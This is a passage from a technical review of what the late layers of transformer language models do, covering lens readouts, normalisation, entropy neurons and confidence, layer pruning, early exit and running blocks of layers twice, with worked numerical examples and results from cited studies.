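Some apparent declines come from the way researchers read the scores. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) shows this in six Pythia models with sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", and the study measured how far its score was ahead of "John" at each layer. In the four smaller models, from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the average lead peaked before the output and then shrank, while in the models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters it was largest at the output.

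The smaller models still preferred "Mary" in at least 99 per cent of prompts, so their late layers reduced its lead without spoiling the answer. Part of the reduction comes from heads that lower the score of a name the model is already about to predict. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues suggest that these heads correct for earlier layers raising that score too far.

Another part comes from the normalisation. Write d for the difference between the unembedding columns of the two names, and σ(l) for the size by which the normalisation divides the stream at layer l. Leaving out the constants that some normalisations add, the lead is

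lead(l) = h(l) · d / σ(l)

Suppose h · d is 60 at a middle layer, where σ is 10, and 80 at the last layer, where σ is 20. The lead falls from 6 to 4, even though the late layers added 20 in favour of "Mary". If we divide by the final σ of 20 at both layers, the lead rises from 3 to 4. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues separated the two effects in the smaller models and found that the heads could not account for the whole decline.

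The result also depends on what "Mary" is compared with. When it was compared with the average of all other vocabulary items instead of with "John", the average score peaked at the final layer in all six models. Both results can be true. If the late layers raise "Mary" by 2 and "John" by 4 but leave most other items unchanged, "Mary" falls by 2 relative to "John" and rises by 2 relative to most other items.

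Normalisation is a much weaker objection to the results with wrong examples in the prompt. Halawi and colleagues counted how often the true label scored higher, not by how much, and dividing two scores by the same positive number never changes which is higher. Normalisation matters more for the correction in image models, which depends on the size of the probabilities. The printed formula applies the unembedding to the stream without normalising it first. If the program does the same, later predictions will look more confident because the stream grows with depth, and this will affect how much weight the middle layer receives.

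## What useful work do the later layers still do?

Even when the right answer can be found at a middle layer, the model may not be able to output it there. The answer may score about the same as several other candidates, or be in a form that only a trained lens can read. Its probability may also be far too high or too low. Later layers can correct these problems without changing the measured point at which the meaning was resolved.

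### Choosing among the candidates

Gupta and colleagues studied tasks that allow only a few answers, such as MMLU, a set of exam questions with options A to D, and judging whether a text is positive or negative. Each prompt began with four worked examples. In Pythia-6.9B, the valid options reached the top ranks of the tuned lens's predictions within roughly the first half of the layers, but their order took longer to settle. On MMLU, the leading letter kept changing, with some bias toward A in the middle layers. On the sentiment task, "positive" stayed ahead on average until the last layer.

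If the model predicts "positive" by default, counting layers as redundant once the final answer first reaches rank 1 treats positive texts as resolved too early, as it does with words like "the". For negative texts, the default is wrong until the late layers replace it.

The patching experiment that checked the tuned lens also tests this account without a lens. When Gupta and colleagues patched a late vector from a sentiment question into an exam question, Pythia-6.9B answered "positive" or "negative" instead of a letter, even though the later layers could still attend to the exam question and its lettered examples. By that depth, the vector at the last position determines which answers are possible, and the remaining layers don't switch them to the letters used in the prompt.

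This is good causal evidence that the model settles the set of options partway through its layers. It is weaker evidence that the model chooses among them later, because either sentiment word counts as a switch. A stricter test would check whether the output matches the answer to the sentiment question that supplied the vector. If the choice comes later, vectors from some layers should transfer a sentiment word but not reliably the right one. Changes in the leading answer letter on MMLU can't show whether this is so, since a model that was only guessing would also switch between letters.

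### Writing the winner in a form the unembedding can read

Lombardo and colleagues divide the whole stack into three phases. They write the matrix of their trained lens as I + A, with I the identity matrix, so that A holds only the correction to each layer's vector. They then find the directions of the residual stream in which A makes its largest corrections, and compare these directions between neighbouring layers. With θ for the angles between two such sets of k directions, the similarity is

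similarity = (1/k) Σ cos θ_r

A value of 1 means that the lens corrects the same directions at both layers. In eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models, the similarity rose with depth, levelled off and then fell. Lombardo and colleagues placed the phase boundaries at the two bends in this curve and compared the boundaries in models of different depths:

| Phase | Average share of depth | Layers gained per ten extra layers, Qwen2.5 | Layers gained per ten extra layers, OLMo2 |
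|---|---|---|---|
| First: candidates enter the stream | 20% | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| Middle: one candidate pulls ahead | 59% | 8.9 | 6.2 |
| Last: the winner takes a readable form | 21% | 0.0 | 1.1 |

In the middle phase, the trained lens improves until it ranks the token the model finally predicts first at about 56 per cent of positions. The plain logit lens starts to close the gap only in the last phase. The updates in that phase grow up to ten times longer and concentrate on fewer directions, and the feed-forward steps contribute more to them than attention does. Lombardo and colleagues conclude that these layers write the predicted token along the directions that the unembedding reads.

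Extra depth therefore mostly lengthens the middle phase, so a boundary given as a share of depth doesn't carry over from one model to another. For instance, a last phase of eight layers would take up 25 per cent of a 32-layer model but only 12.5 per cent of a 64-layer one.

The division into exactly three phases is partly a product of the method, which picks one bend in each half of the curve and so always returns two boundaries. Similarity may also fall near the top simply because the ideal correction shrinks to zero at the output, where the logit lens is exact, and the main directions of a very small correction may be mostly noise. The growth of the updates and the improvement of the logit lens don't depend on where the boundaries lie, so they are better evidence for the last phase. Lombardo and colleagues made no interventions. Their data show that the middle phase grows with depth, but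 not that the added layers mainly choose between tokens.

### Lowering the wrong candidates

Lombardo and colleagues call part of the middle phase "overriding" because they think updates there displace the tokens competing with the model's eventual prediction. At layer 1, that prediction is among the trained lens's top five tokens about twice as often as it is in first place. In the last phase, the ratio is only 1.2 to 1.5, so the predicted token does move ahead of its competitors.

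But we can't tell from these figures whether the layers raise the winning token's score or lower the others. The softmax depends only on differences between scores, so raising "New" by 2 has the same effect as lowering every other token by 2. Suppression differs from promotion only when it targets particular tokens. For example, if a layer lowers "Manhattan" alone, "Brooklyn" gains probability along with "New".

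Some attention heads in the smaller Pythia models perform targeted suppression by lowering the score of a name the model is about to predict. Later layers also suppress very common words. Early readouts consist largely of words like "the", and later layers overturn most of these guesses. Even the last layer of a small Pythia model has a neuron that lowers the scores of common tokens and raises those of rare ones. Its main effect is on the model's confidence.

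### Setting the confidence

Training penalises the model according to the probability of the correct token:

loss = −ln P(correct token)

A model can therefore reduce its loss without ever changing its top token. Suppose that after "The Statue of Liberty is located in" the vocabulary has only three tokens, "New", "Manhattan" and "Brooklyn", with scores of 3, 1 and 0. The softmax gives "New" a probability of

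e³ / (e³ + e¹ + e⁰) = 20.1 / 23.8 = 84 per cent

The table shows the effect of two changes to the scores. Each cell gives the token's probability and, in brackets, the loss if that token is correct.

| Scores | "New" | "Manhattan" | "Brooklyn" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 0 (original) | 84% (0.17) | 11% (2.17) | 4% (3.17) |
| 1.5, 0.5, 0 (all halved) | 63% (0.46) | 23% (1.46) | 14% (1.96) |
| 2.5, 1, 0.5 (common tokens lowered, rare ones raised) | 74% (0.31) | 16% (1.81) | 10% (2.31) |

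"New" ranks first in every row. Halving the scores raises the loss when "New" is correct and lowers it when it isn't. If "New" is correct in 60 of 100 such cases, "Manhattan" in 25 and "Brooklyn" in 15, halving lowers the average loss from 1.12 to 0.94. If the counts are 90, 7 and 3, halving raises the average loss from 0.40 to 0.58. A model therefore needs some indication of how reliable its prediction is to set its confidence well.

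Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, explained how neurons in the last feed-forward step can shrink all the scores together. Leaving out constants, the score of a token v is

score(v) = h · u_v / σ

where u_v is again the token's column in the unembedding and σ the divisor in the final normalisation. Doubling the whole vector h would change nothing, because σ would double too. But these neurons, called entropy neurons, add a vector at almost right angles to every column of the unembedding. The products h · u_v stay nearly the same while σ grows, so every score shrinks by the same factor. To halve the scores of a stream of length 100, the neurons would have to add a vector of length 173, since √(100² + 173²) ≈ 200. Real changes are usually much smaller.

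Haim and McNamee compare the length of the final vector to an inverse temperature, a factor that sharpens or flattens all the probabilities at once. This is correct when the vector goes straight into the unembedding, but with the normalisation in between, the sharpness depends on how much of the vector lies in directions that the unembedding uses.

Stolfo and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small's unembedding hardly responds to about a dozen of the residual stream's 768 directions, and that the entropy neurons write almost exclusively to those. It is surprising that such directions exist, because the model turns 768 numbers into 50,257 scores and could use every direction to distinguish between tokens.

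To confirm the mechanism, researchers fixed a neuron at its average activity and measured the change in loss twice, once letting σ respond and once holding it constant. For 100 randomly chosen neurons in the last layer, the two results hardly differed. For six entropy neurons, holding σ constant removed much of the effect, and in some cases most of it. In Llama 2 7B, removing entropy neurons changed how spread out the probabilities were but rarely which token was most likely.

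One of these neurons in GPT-2 Small lowers the model's confidence, which slightly increases the loss when the model is right but prevents very large losses when it is confidently wrong. The effect is clearest in repeated text. Stolfo and colleagues repeated passages of 100 tokens, so that in the second half the model could copy each next token from the first and became very confident. When they capped the neuron's activity at its first-half average, the entropy of the output, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread, fell by up to 70 per cent.

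Other neurons in the last layer shift each token's score in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. When a model is uncertain, its output tends to resemble the overall token frequencies, and these neurons can push it in that direction. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, one such neuron unexpectedly does this by lowering the scores of common tokens and raising those of rare ones.

The last row of the table shows how this is possible. Suppose "New" makes up 67 per cent of these tokens in the training text, "Manhattan" 24 and "Brooklyn" 9. The original prediction gives them 84, 11 and 4 per cent, so the probability of "New" is higher than its frequency. Lowering it therefore brings the prediction closer to the frequencies. Unlike a change in σ, a large enough shift of this kind can change the top token. In the example, a shift three times as large would make "New" and "Brooklyn"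 equally likely.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested the role of σ by taking it away. They replaced it with a constant in one normalisation after another, training the GPT-2 models a little further each time. In GPT-2 Medium, fixing the three strongest entropy neurons at their average activity had raised the loss of the original model, but it had no effect on the new one. The new model was also overconfident. The entropy of its output fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints the first figure as 0.0019, which lies outside its own confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020.)

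Baroni and colleagues think the increase in overconfidence is too large for the neurons to account for all of it. They also compare these figures with the original model rather than the control model that had the same extra training, so the training itself may have contributed. On a filtered collection of texts, the loss of the models without σ was only 0.03 to 0.10 higher than that of the best version with it. A difference of 0.10 corresponds to about a 10 per cent lower probability for the correct token. The entropy neurons may contribute more than this, because the extra training may have let other parts of the model take over their function.

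Not all newer models fit the description from GPT-2. Stolfo and colleagues argued that entropy neurons must be important because they have large weights, which training penalises. But according to *Context Copying Modulation* (2025), the entropy neurons in Llama 3 8B have smaller weights than other neurons. This affects a result from *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), which looked for the cause of differences in confidence between base models and the versions trained further to act as assistants. It found largely the same entropy neurons in both and concluded that they couldn't explain the difference. But it searched only the quarter of neurons with the largest weights, so it would miss many entropy neurons in a model like Llama 3 8B. It also compared the neurons' weights, and a neuron with unchanged output weights can still be more or less active after further training.

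In *Calibration Across Layers*, Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025) tested several models on MMLU and found that the upper layers keep adjusting confidence after the model has become certain of its choice. They also found a direction in the residual stream along which a small push improved calibration without reducing accuracy. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) measured how well the confidence at earlier layers predicts whether the final layer's answer is correct. It found that, for questions in several languages, intermediate layers can provide better-calibrated confidence than the last one. The late layers can therefore improve the model's choice while leaving its confidence poorly calibrated.

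### From a fact to its wording

Knowing a fact doesn't determine the next word, because the same fact can appear in many sentences. Lei and Cooper (2025), in *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs*, asked Llama models about chemical elements in two ways. After a prompt like "Mg's group is", the next word should be the number of the element's column in the periodic table. The reply to a question like "What is the group of Mg?" usually starts with a word such as "The".

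At each layer, they trained a linear probe to read the group from the vector at the last position. On the prompts that call for the number, the probe did well in the middle layers and again at the end. On the questions, it did considerably worse in the later layers, and the gap widened with depth, especially in the smaller models. The middle layers held the fact in both cases, but after a question the late layers had to begin a sentence. The reply can still include the number, because the model can retrieve it again a few words later.

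In a second experiment, Lei and Cooper described each element by its atomic number and its position around a spiral. From these coordinates and the vectors of other elements, they calculated the vector a missing element should have at layer 20 of the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B. When they inserted this vector at the end of a prompt asking for the atomic number, more than 70 per cent of the answers were within 2 of the correct number. The later layers can therefore translate a position on a spiral into a number token. But 60 layers remain after the insertion, so the translation may well happen before the second half of the model.

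Lei and Cooper used only English prompts. A multilingual model may also have to choose between "New York" and the Spanish "Nueva York". If its middle layers represent the city the same way for both, later layers must choose between "New" and "Nueva". Translation experiments by Sia and colleagues hint at how deep in the model the choice of language happens. Llama 7B needed the example translations, its main clue to the output language, for about four more layers when translating into French than into English. The model may need more layers to prepare French output, or French may be harder for it.

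Patching could test whether a model settles the concept before the language. For example, a researcher could take the vector at the last position of a Spanish prompt asking which country Paris is in and insert it into an English prompt asking the same about London. If the concept is settled first, vectors from some middle layers should change the answer to "France", while vectors from higher layers should change it to "Francia".

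### Making up for a disabled part

Later layers can also hide the effect of disabling an earlier part of the model. To measure this, a researcher can remove an attention head and compare the direct effect with the total effect. The direct effect is how much the answer's score falls when all later layers keep their outputs from the normal run. The total effect is how much it falls when those layers run again on the changed stream.

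compensation = direct effect − total effect

If removing the head directly lowers the score by 4, but the score falls by only 1 once the later layers have responded, those layers have made up for the other 3.

Some compensation comes from normalisation and requires no response from any layer. Suppose the final stream has length 100 and "New" leads by 5. One head contributes 1 of this lead, and its output has length 60 and is at right angles to everything else. Removing the head cuts the lead to 4 and the stream's length to 80. Since σ shrinks in proportion to the length, the lead after normalisation is unchanged (4 × 100/80 = 5). These numbers are exaggerated, but normalisation does matter in practice. For the attention heads in GPT-2 Small, Baroni and colleagues compared the exact effect of subtracting a head's output from the final vector with an estimate that kept σ fixed. The two differed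 on average by 49 per cent of the size of the effect. This figure includes errors in both directions, so only part of it is compensation.

Later parts can also respond actively to the loss of an earlier part just by doing their usual job. In Stolfo and colleagues' experiment, induction heads make the model confident on repeated passages by looking for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicting the token that followed it. When the researchers disabled three of these heads in GPT-2 Small, the activity of the entropy neuron that holds confidence down fell almost to its level on text without repetition. Disabling the heads lowers the model's confidence, and the neuron's reduced activity should restore a little of it. However, the experiment measured the neuron's activity and not how much of the prediction recovered. Heads that lower the score of an expected name should respond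 similarly, lowering it less when an earlier part no longer raises it.

In the second half of Llama 3.1 70B, layers probably do little to compensate for a skipped layer, since skipping one there hardly changed the updates made by the layers after it. Skipping an early layer changed later updates a great deal, but those changes may be errors caused by the skip rather than corrections for it. Distinguishing the two would require comparing direct and total effects.

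### Which of these jobs are refinement?

Changing σ is the clearest case of refinement because it doesn't change the tokens' ranking, and no later layer depends on the result, since the neurons that do it are in the last layer. Small shifts towards or away from common tokens are also refinement, and so is suppression that corrects an exaggerated score.

Choosing among options is new computation if the model hasn't yet compared them. On a multiple-choice exam question, knowing that the answer is one of four letters doesn't determine which one, so the layers that choose the letter must do further computation. If the model has already worked out the answer at an earlier position, the late layers may only have to retrieve it, but that is still part of recall rather than refinement. Late layers also do useful work when they suppress a wrong answer that was the leading candidate, and when they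 choose whether to start a sentence or state a number, because the fact alone doesn't determine how the reply begins.

The later layers also write the winning token in a readable form. The model's own unembedding can't read the token without this step. A trained lens can already find it, though, so the step doesn't produce a new result, and it doesn't necessarily make the prediction more accurate. Compensation isn't a separate kind of work, because a smaller σ only rescales what is already in the stream, and a neuron that becomes less active after an induction head is lost is still adjusting confidence.

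## What happens when the later layers are removed or repeated?

If the late layers choose between candidates, set the confidence and correct mistakes, removing them should hurt performance wherever those jobs matter. Csordás and colleagues temporarily skipped single layers to measure their influence. Other researchers permanently remove whole blocks of layers, usually to make a model cheaper to run, or run a block twice to try to improve the model.

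Every layer reads and writes a vector of the same size, so a program can connect any layer's output to any other layer's input. In an eight-layer model, the main procedures look like this:

| Procedure | Order in which the layers run |
|---|---|
| Normal run | 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 |
| Deleting a block (5 to 7) | 1 2 3 4 8 |
| Swapping neighbours (5 and 6) | 1 2 3 4 6 5 7 8 |
| Early exit after layer 5 | 1 2 3 4 5, then the unembedding |
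| Running a block twice (4 and 5) | 1 2 3 4 5 4 5 6 7 8 |

### Choosing which layers to delete

Deleting a block should do little harm if the vector that enters it resembles the vector that leaves it, because the next layer then receives roughly the input it expects. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, turned this into a rule. For a block of n layers starting at layer l, they measured the angle between the two vectors:

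d(l, n) = (1/π) arccos [ h(l) · h(l+n) / (|h(l)| |h(l+n)|) ]

A distance of 0 means the two vectors point the same way, and 0.5 means they are at right angles. Gromov and colleagues combined this distance over many texts, using only the last token of each because only that token can draw on the whole text. They then deleted the block of n layers with the smallest distance.

ShortGPT, a method by Men and colleagues, scores each layer separately. Its score, Block Influence, depends on the cosine similarity between a layer's input and output:

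influence(l) = 1 − average cosine between h(l) and h(l+1)

The method deletes the layers with the lowest influence, which need not be neighbours. The two rules can disagree. If layer 20 turns the stream by 30 degrees and layer 21 turns it back, both layers have high influence, but the pair has a distance of zero. Ten layers that each turn the stream by 5 degrees in the same direction all have low influence, yet together they turn it by 50 degrees. Neither rule measures the effect on the prediction, so both can select a layer whose small update determines the prediction.

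Gromov and colleagues found that neighbouring layers are more similar deep in the stack than near the bottom, except for the very last layer. This suggested an even simpler rule of keeping the last layer and deleting downwards from the one below it. To remove 32 layers from an 80-layer model, this rule deletes layers 48 to 79. The layers on either side of the gap no longer fit together well, so Gromov and colleagues "healed" the model by training small added matrices on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text. After healing, the simpler rule did nearly as well as the rule based on angles.

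### The first results

Gromov and colleagues tested the pruned models on MMLU's four-option exam questions. As they removed more layers, accuracy stayed almost flat and then fell abruptly to about 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing. This happened after they removed 45 to 55 per cent of the layers in the Llama 2 models, 35 per cent in Mistral 7B, 25 per cent in Phi-2 and 20 per cent in the first Qwen models. Almost half of the layers therefore seemed unnecessary for this test in the Llama 2 models, but not in the others.

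In Llama 2 70B, the healed model's loss on web text rose slowly until at least 80 per cent of the layers were gone, with no jump where MMLU accuracy collapsed. Average loss is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular ability has survived. Scores fell with any amount of pruning on GSM8K, a set of math problems, and HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text. Gromov and colleagues concluded that the lower layers probably store most of the knowledge needed to answer exam questions, while the deeper layers matter for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

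Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) made smaller changes in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleting one layer at a time from GPT-2 and Pythia models or swapping two neighbouring layers. They then compared the predictions with the original model's on a million tokens of text. Without retraining, the altered models kept 72 to 95 per cent of the original top predictions, and models with more layers were more robust. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one, which suggests that a layer can often function one position earlier or later. Lad and colleagues used their results to propose four stages of processing.

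The models were most robust to changes in their middle layers. Removing the first layer was catastrophic in all of them, and swapping the last two was catastrophic in Pythia, though GPT-2 largely kept its predictions. GPT-2's training randomly switched off parts of the network, which may have made it rely less on any single part. Belrose and colleagues had earlier found that removing the first layer did serious damage, but removing any other single layer hardly affected how well the model predicted text on average.

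The last layer or two often make large updates, and Gromov and colleagues had to keep the final one, so the most removable layers are not simply the latest. The layers just below can look removable by the angle rule because they change the stream's direction so little, while deleting or swapping single layers does the least damage in the middle. All these tests average over ordinary text or use multiple-choice answers, so they could miss a layer that matters for only a few kinds of token.

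### Pruned models can choose an answer but not work it out

Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed single layers from Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and had the models write solutions to math and programming problems. Removing certain layers caused accuracy to drop sharply, and the depth of these layers differed between models. Some early layers in Qwen and some deep ones in Llama were almost unnecessary. Removing layers affected the summarising of news articles much less than math or programming.

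A test with arithmetic problems such as (7 + 5) − 6 helps explain the drops. Shrestha and colleagues looked only at the first token of the answer, so the model didn't have to write out any reasoning. In Llama, removing a layer near the middle often made the correct token much less likely. So removing middle layers may do little harm on average text because such text contains little arithmetic. In Qwen, deeper layers were more important for calculations, and removing layer 23 of 28 also made the model leave brackets unclosed in its programs. Without layer 24 of 32, Mistral still gave valid answers but then continued with rambling text, so that layer seems to help it stop.

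Shrestha and colleagues also removed a quarter of the layers at once, then tried to recover the lost performance by training the pruned model on the original model's answers to a collection of prompts. For Llama, pruned by Block Influence, this restored about 90 per cent of the original accuracy on classification tests, which only compare the probabilities of a few given answers. On tasks where the model has to write its own answer, the best result for the same model was 63.4 per cent of the original performance, and most other pruned models were below 65 per cent.

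In a more favourable test, they retrained all the weights on solutions to GSM8K problems, which the original models had written, and then tested the pruned models on new problems from the same collection:

| Model | Original accuracy | Pruned and retrained | Share of original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 51.5% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.4% | 65.2% | 73% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.1% | 11.3% | 25% |

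Before retraining, the pruned Llama solved 0.9 per cent of the problems and the pruned Qwen 2.1 per cent, so retraining restored a good deal of the lost accuracy in these two models. But a large gap remained, even though they were retrained on the same type of problem as in the test. Much longer training may not close the gap either. Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth had half of its layers removed and was then trained on about 94 billion tokens. Even after further training on the original model's answers, it solved only 23.9 per cent of GSM8K problems. The comparison is only suggestive, because this model lost twice as large a share of its layers as the other two.

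He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, found a similar contrast when they removed parts of layers. They took eight attention steps or eight feed-forward steps out of Mistral 7B, selected by estimated importance rather than by depth:

| Accuracy or score | Full model | Without 8 attention steps | Without 8 feed-forward steps |
|---|---|---|---|
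| Multiple choice, average of five tests | 69.3 | 69.8 | 64.3 |
| Written answers, average of five tests | 22.3 | 13.2 | 0.8 |
| GSM8K alone | 48.4 | 36.2 | 0.0 |

Removing eight attention steps cut the model's score on written answers by about 40 per cent, but multiple-choice questions alone would make those steps look redundant. The damage can also appear suddenly. Qwen2.5 7B still solved a simple word problem without four attention steps, but without eight it produced a string of unrelated words and digits.

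### Why written answers fail first

In March 2026, He and colleagues proposed an explanation based on how a small error passes through the last steps of the computation. At each step of writing an answer, they replaced one layer with its pruned version and measured how much the residual vector, the scores and the probabilities changed. The vector and the scores usually kept almost the same direction, except at the first and last layers, but the probabilities changed much more.

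For a change Δh to the vector h, they derive the approximation

1 − cosine(h, h + Δh) ≈ |Δh⊥|² / (2|h|²)

where Δh⊥ is the part of the change at right angles to h. If h has length 100 and this part has length 10, the cosine falls only to 0.995. A similar formula applies to the scores. But the softmax is exponential, so it magnifies the differences between the leading tokens. Suppose a model has to choose between "24" and "48", with scores of 10 and 9, and pruning changes them to 9.5 and 9.7. The cosine between the two pairs of scores is 0.998, but the probability of "24" falls from 73 to 45 per cent, and the cosine between the pairs of probabilities is only 0.86.

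In a multiple-choice test, the program compares only a few option letters, once. He et al. find that the relative probabilities of these tokens are fairly stable. When the model writes an answer, by contrast, any token in the vocabulary can become the most probable, and each token the program selects becomes part of the text the model continues. If the model writes "48" instead of "24", every later step of the solution starts from a wrong number.

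Even rare deviations add up in this way. Suppose a pruned model chooses the same token as the original 98 per cent of the time, and that deviations are independent. The chance that it writes T tokens without any deviation is

P = 0.98^T

If a model with altered layers has a 98 per cent chance of choosing the same token as the original at each step, its chance of matching the original is 82 per cent over 10 tokens and about 13 per cent over 100. A 90 per cent chance of matching over 100 tokens would require about 99.9 per cent agreement per token. At 95 per cent, the top of the range that Lad and colleagues reported for changing one or two layers, the chance of matching over 100 tokens is 0.6 per cent.

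The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because many deviations are harmless. Writing "in total" instead of "altogether" doesn't make a solution wrong. Deviations may also cluster in certain texts. If the deviation rate were zero in half of all texts and 4 per cent of tokens in the other half, average agreement would still be 98 per cent, but about 51 per cent of 100-token texts would have no deviations. However, once a pruned model writes a strange word, it has to continue from text unlike its training data, which makes further errors more likely.

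The softmax can't be the whole explanation, because it never changes the order of the scores. A program that always takes the top token makes the same choice from the scores as from the probabilities. In the example, "48" already scored higher than "24" before the softmax, even though the cosine was near 1. Stretching the probabilities directly affects the choice of token only when the program samples at random. Accumulated errors can't explain everything either, since the arithmetic test by Shrestha and colleagues needed only one token. Some pruned models are worse at the computation itself, and writing a long answer gives them more chances to fail.

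### Stopping early for easy tokens

Deletion removes the same layers for every token. With early exit, a program can stop at layer 20 for an easy token and use all 32 layers for a hard one. After certain layers, it computes a prediction with the unembedding or a trained lens, and stops if the top token's probability exceeds a threshold, such as 90 per cent. It can also require a large lead over the second token, or the same top token at several checks in a row. None of these rules guarantees that the model would have predicted the same token after its final layer.

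The checks also take computation. In the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, the unembedding contains 1,600 × 50,257, or about 80 million, weights, while the matrices of one layer contain about 12 × 1,600², or 31 million. One full check therefore takes about as much computation as 2.6 layers, so a program that made one after every layer would add more computation than it could save. Checking at only a few depths takes less, as does using a small classifier trained to estimate from the vector whether to stop.

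Stopping early creates a harder problem for later tokens. In each layer, attention compares the current position with a *key* for every earlier position and collects a *value* from it. The layer computes both from the vector that enters it at that earlier position, and the program stores them for reuse. Suppose the model stops at layer 20 at the word "in" and predicts "New". Layers 21 to 32 then have no keys or values for "in", so if the next token needs all 32 layers, attention in those upper layers can't use that position. Running the prompt through the full model first prevents gaps there, but they accumulate as the model writes.

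One solution is to compute the missing keys and values from the layer 20 vector, as if the skipped layers had added nothing to it. In a model like GPT-2, this takes only about a sixth of the skipped layers' matrix computation, but the keys and values are slightly wrong. Csordás and colleagues' results suggest that these errors may do little harm, because skipping a second-half layer at earlier tokens barely affected later ones. However, they skipped one layer at a time, while early exit skips all the remaining layers. Another solution is to wait until a later token needs the upper layers and then run the earlier positions through them too. This gives exact keys and values, but the program ends up doing most of the arithmetic it had skipped. It can still save time, because graphics processors often handle several positions almost as fast as one.

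If a share q of the tokens stops at layer r of n, the saving in layer computation is

saving = q × (1 − r/n)

If 60 per cent of tokens stop at layer 20 of 32, the model saves 22.5 per cent of its layer computation. Computing the missing keys and values from copied vectors reduces the saving to about 19 per cent, and checking whether each token can stop reduces it further. The rule that Geva and colleagues tested on WikiLM saved a similar share when stopping early didn't change the predicted token.

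*Skip a Layer or Loop it?* (2025) proposes choosing which layers to skip and which to repeat for each input. A search through the possible layer sequences finds some that solve problems the normal sequence gets wrong. But according to *Dynamic Routing as a New Dimension for Test-time Versatility of LLMs* (2026), the search uses the correct answer to recognise a good sequence. This is the same problem as choosing the best layer in hindsight. Later methods train a predictor to choose the sequence in advance, but these also learn from the answers to particular tasks and transfer poorly to others.

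### Running a block twice

If some layers gradually improve a result, running them again might improve it further. David Noel Ng (2026) tested this idea in *LLM Neuroanatomy*. He used Qwen2-72B, which has 80 layers, and repeated every possible block of consecutive layers once, without changing any weights. He compared the more than 3,000 resulting versions on 16 very hard arithmetic questions, which the model had to answer without writing out any steps, and on a test of predicting people's emotions in social situations.

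The best version ran layers 45 to 51 twice (counting from 0). These layers lie between 56 and 65 per cent of depth, in the second half of the model, though Ng calls them middle layers. He applied the same repetition to a version of Qwen2-72B with further training and submitted the result to a public leaderboard, where it took first place. The repetition raised the model's average score by 2.6 per cent. Scores rose 17.7 per cent on reasoning about stories and 8.2 per cent on hard math, but fell 2.1 per cent on following instructions. Ng hadn't used the leaderboard's tests to choose which layers to repeat, so these gains are better evidence than the scores from his search.

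Repeating almost any of the last 20 layers made arithmetic worse, but repeating any of the last 10 had almost no effect on predicting emotions. Ng thinks the late layers translate an internal result into words, so repeating them starts a second translation from the wrong kind of input. Arithmetic may suffer more because one wrong digit can change an answer greatly, while an estimate of how angry someone feels can be slightly off and still be good.

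In *LLM Neuroanatomy II* (2026), Ng repeated the search with the 64-layer Qwen3.5-27B and again found that repeating blocks of layers helped in the middle of the model but not near the edges. He then measured the best 397 versions on larger tests of arithmetic (120 questions) and emotion (139 social situations), both scored from 0 to 1. Running layers 26 to 33 twice raised the arithmetic score by 0.028 and the emotion score by 0.101. Running only layer 33 twice produced most of both gains, raising the scores by 0.018 and 0.095. This fits poorly with Ng's earlier view that the model needs to repeat a whole "circuit" of several layers.

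Independent tests only partly support him. Panuganti (2026), in *CircuitProbe*, also an individual researcher, repeated blocks in smaller models and measured the change in accuracy on 250 questions:

| Model | Parameters | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | +2.4 |
| TinyLlama | 1.1 billion | +10.0 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | +0.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | +4.8 |
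| Mistral | 7.2 billion | −5.6 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7.6 billion | −1.6 |

With 250 questions, an accuracy near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 3 points, so the smaller changes could easily be chance. Ng had the clearest success with a large model, whereas Panuganti found gains only in small ones, but Panuganti's models were all much smaller than Ng's. Their results also differ on which layers to repeat. Panuganti's best blocks were often in the first quarter of the stack, and Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar (2025), in *Layer Duplication in LLMs*, also found that repeating the first attention layers often helps. The results are more consistent in showing that repeating late layers can do harm. In the 28-layer Qwen2.5 7B, repeating a block at layers 23 to 26 reduced the math score by 33.1 per cent.

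Small tests can be very misleading here. Repeating an early block raised Mistral's accuracy on a short reasoning test from 29.4 to 70.6 per cent, but lowered its accuracy on the 250 questions. Those percentages match 5 and 12 correct answers out of 17, so the short test probably had only 17 questions.

Simple repetition failed completely in *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (Lys, Gripon and colleagues, 2026). When they ran a block of Gemma 2 2B three times, accuracy on a test of resolving pronouns fell for every choice of block, in some cases almost to chance. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, explain why this can happen. Suppose a block normally moves the vector by 10 units in some direction. A second pass moves it by roughly another 10, and the layers above receive a vector that they never saw in training. Chen and colleagues therefore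 divide the movement into K smaller steps. With g for the block, each step is

x(k+1) = (1 − 1/K) · x(k) + (1/K) · g(x(k))

With K = 2, the block first moves the vector by 5 units. It then runs again from the new point, and the program adds half of that movement too. The vector ends up about as far from its starting point as usual, but the second half of the movement can depend on the result of the first.

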